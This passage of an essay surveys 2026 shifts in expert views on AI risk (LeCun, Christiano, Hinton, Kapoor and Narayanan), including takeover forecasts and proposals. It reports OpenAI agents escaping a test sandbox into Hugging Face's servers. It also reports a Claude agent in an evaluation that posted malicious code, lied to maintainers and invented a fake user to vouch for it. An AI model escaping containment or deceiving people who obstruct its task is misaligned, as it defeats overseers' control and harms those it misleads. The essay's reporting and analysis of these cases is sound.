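LeCun has adjusted his view of what the models can do but not his view of the risk. He has left Meta and is executive chairman of AMI Labs, which is developing a different kind of AI, so he too now stands to gain commercially if language models disappoint. In May 2026 he told Axios that AI tools were powerful but "still not very good at reasoning" and would not reach human level "for quite a while". He called extinction fears "extremely destructive" and said they were making some high-school students depressed. In October he told Fortune that he had "zero concerns" about human extinction (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). Later that month he said in Seoul that current AI merely reproduces accumulated human knowledge, except in mathematics and software development,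 a Korean news site reported (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). The exception is a large one because he had doubted that the models could reason. He still dismissed an AI takeover as science fiction, arguing that AI improves gradually and in many fields, so no all-powerful machine will suddenly appear.

The evidence on control is more troubling for him. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's servers, as Sinha describes. The agents did not take permanent control of anything, but OpenAI had failed to contain its own systems.

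*'I think he's completely deluded'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that LeCun blamed leaky sandboxes, the sealed environments in which developers test software. Sinha dislikes phrases such as "rogue agency" because they make software sound like a person. Both objections are fair, but a gap in the sandbox does not explain why the agents went through it. The incident is also awkward for LeCun's 2023 proposal to regulate products but not research, since the harm came from a test.

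In Toronto that November, Paul Christiano, who helped to develop the method of training models on human ratings, described another case. According to Field, a Claude agent in an evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute posted malicious code on a public software site. When the project's maintainers stood in its way, it lied to them and created a second, fake user to vouch for the code. The agent deceived people because they were an obstacle to its task, and it did so without the drive to dominate that LeCun, perhaps rightly, says machines lack.

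That is still a long way from the takeover that Christiano fears. In *Driverless*, Wells (2026) quotes his definition of it as a situation in which AI systems "call the shots" on Earth and a person trying to stop them would be as ineffective as one trying to stop the US military. Christiano told the Toronto audience that the risk of this happening within three years was high. At the same event, Hinton said that superintelligence was closer than he had ever believed and that nobody knew how to keep it under control.

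A week later Christiano put the risk of a takeover in the next year closer to 10% than to 1%, and higher if developers raced ahead without precautions. He gave superintelligence about a one-in-three chance of arriving in the same period if there was no slowdown across the industry. These are one expert's judgments, and he admitted that his view of what the companies should do is not widely held.

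Christiano's proposal resembles the pause letter's, but his reason is different. Constantin reports that he called on AI companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them from theft, which might take six to 12 months. Otherwise, he argued, a company that later slowed down for safety could lose its lead to whoever had stolen its methods. Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, though he said he was speaking as a private citizen. His forecast of superintelligence might serve as marketing for OpenAI, but a halt to its algorithmic research would be expensive for the company.

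Kapoor and Narayanan have moved some way from their 2023 position but have not joined the other side. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call advanced AI transformative, expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. They still think the speed at which people and organisations change will limit its effects more than the models' abilities will. In their first tests of open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading AI agents produced, and they see a "growing chasm" between such work and tasks whose answers are easy to check. Mathematical proofs are easy to check, so the theorems do not contradict their view.

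They accept that slowing down can gain valuable time, but they criticise both the executives who expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle and the opponents of the industry who rely mainly on slowing its progress. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available whatever any one laboratory does, so they want governments and other institutions to put more effort into resilience, a society's ability to withstand misuse and accidents. They consider resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks.
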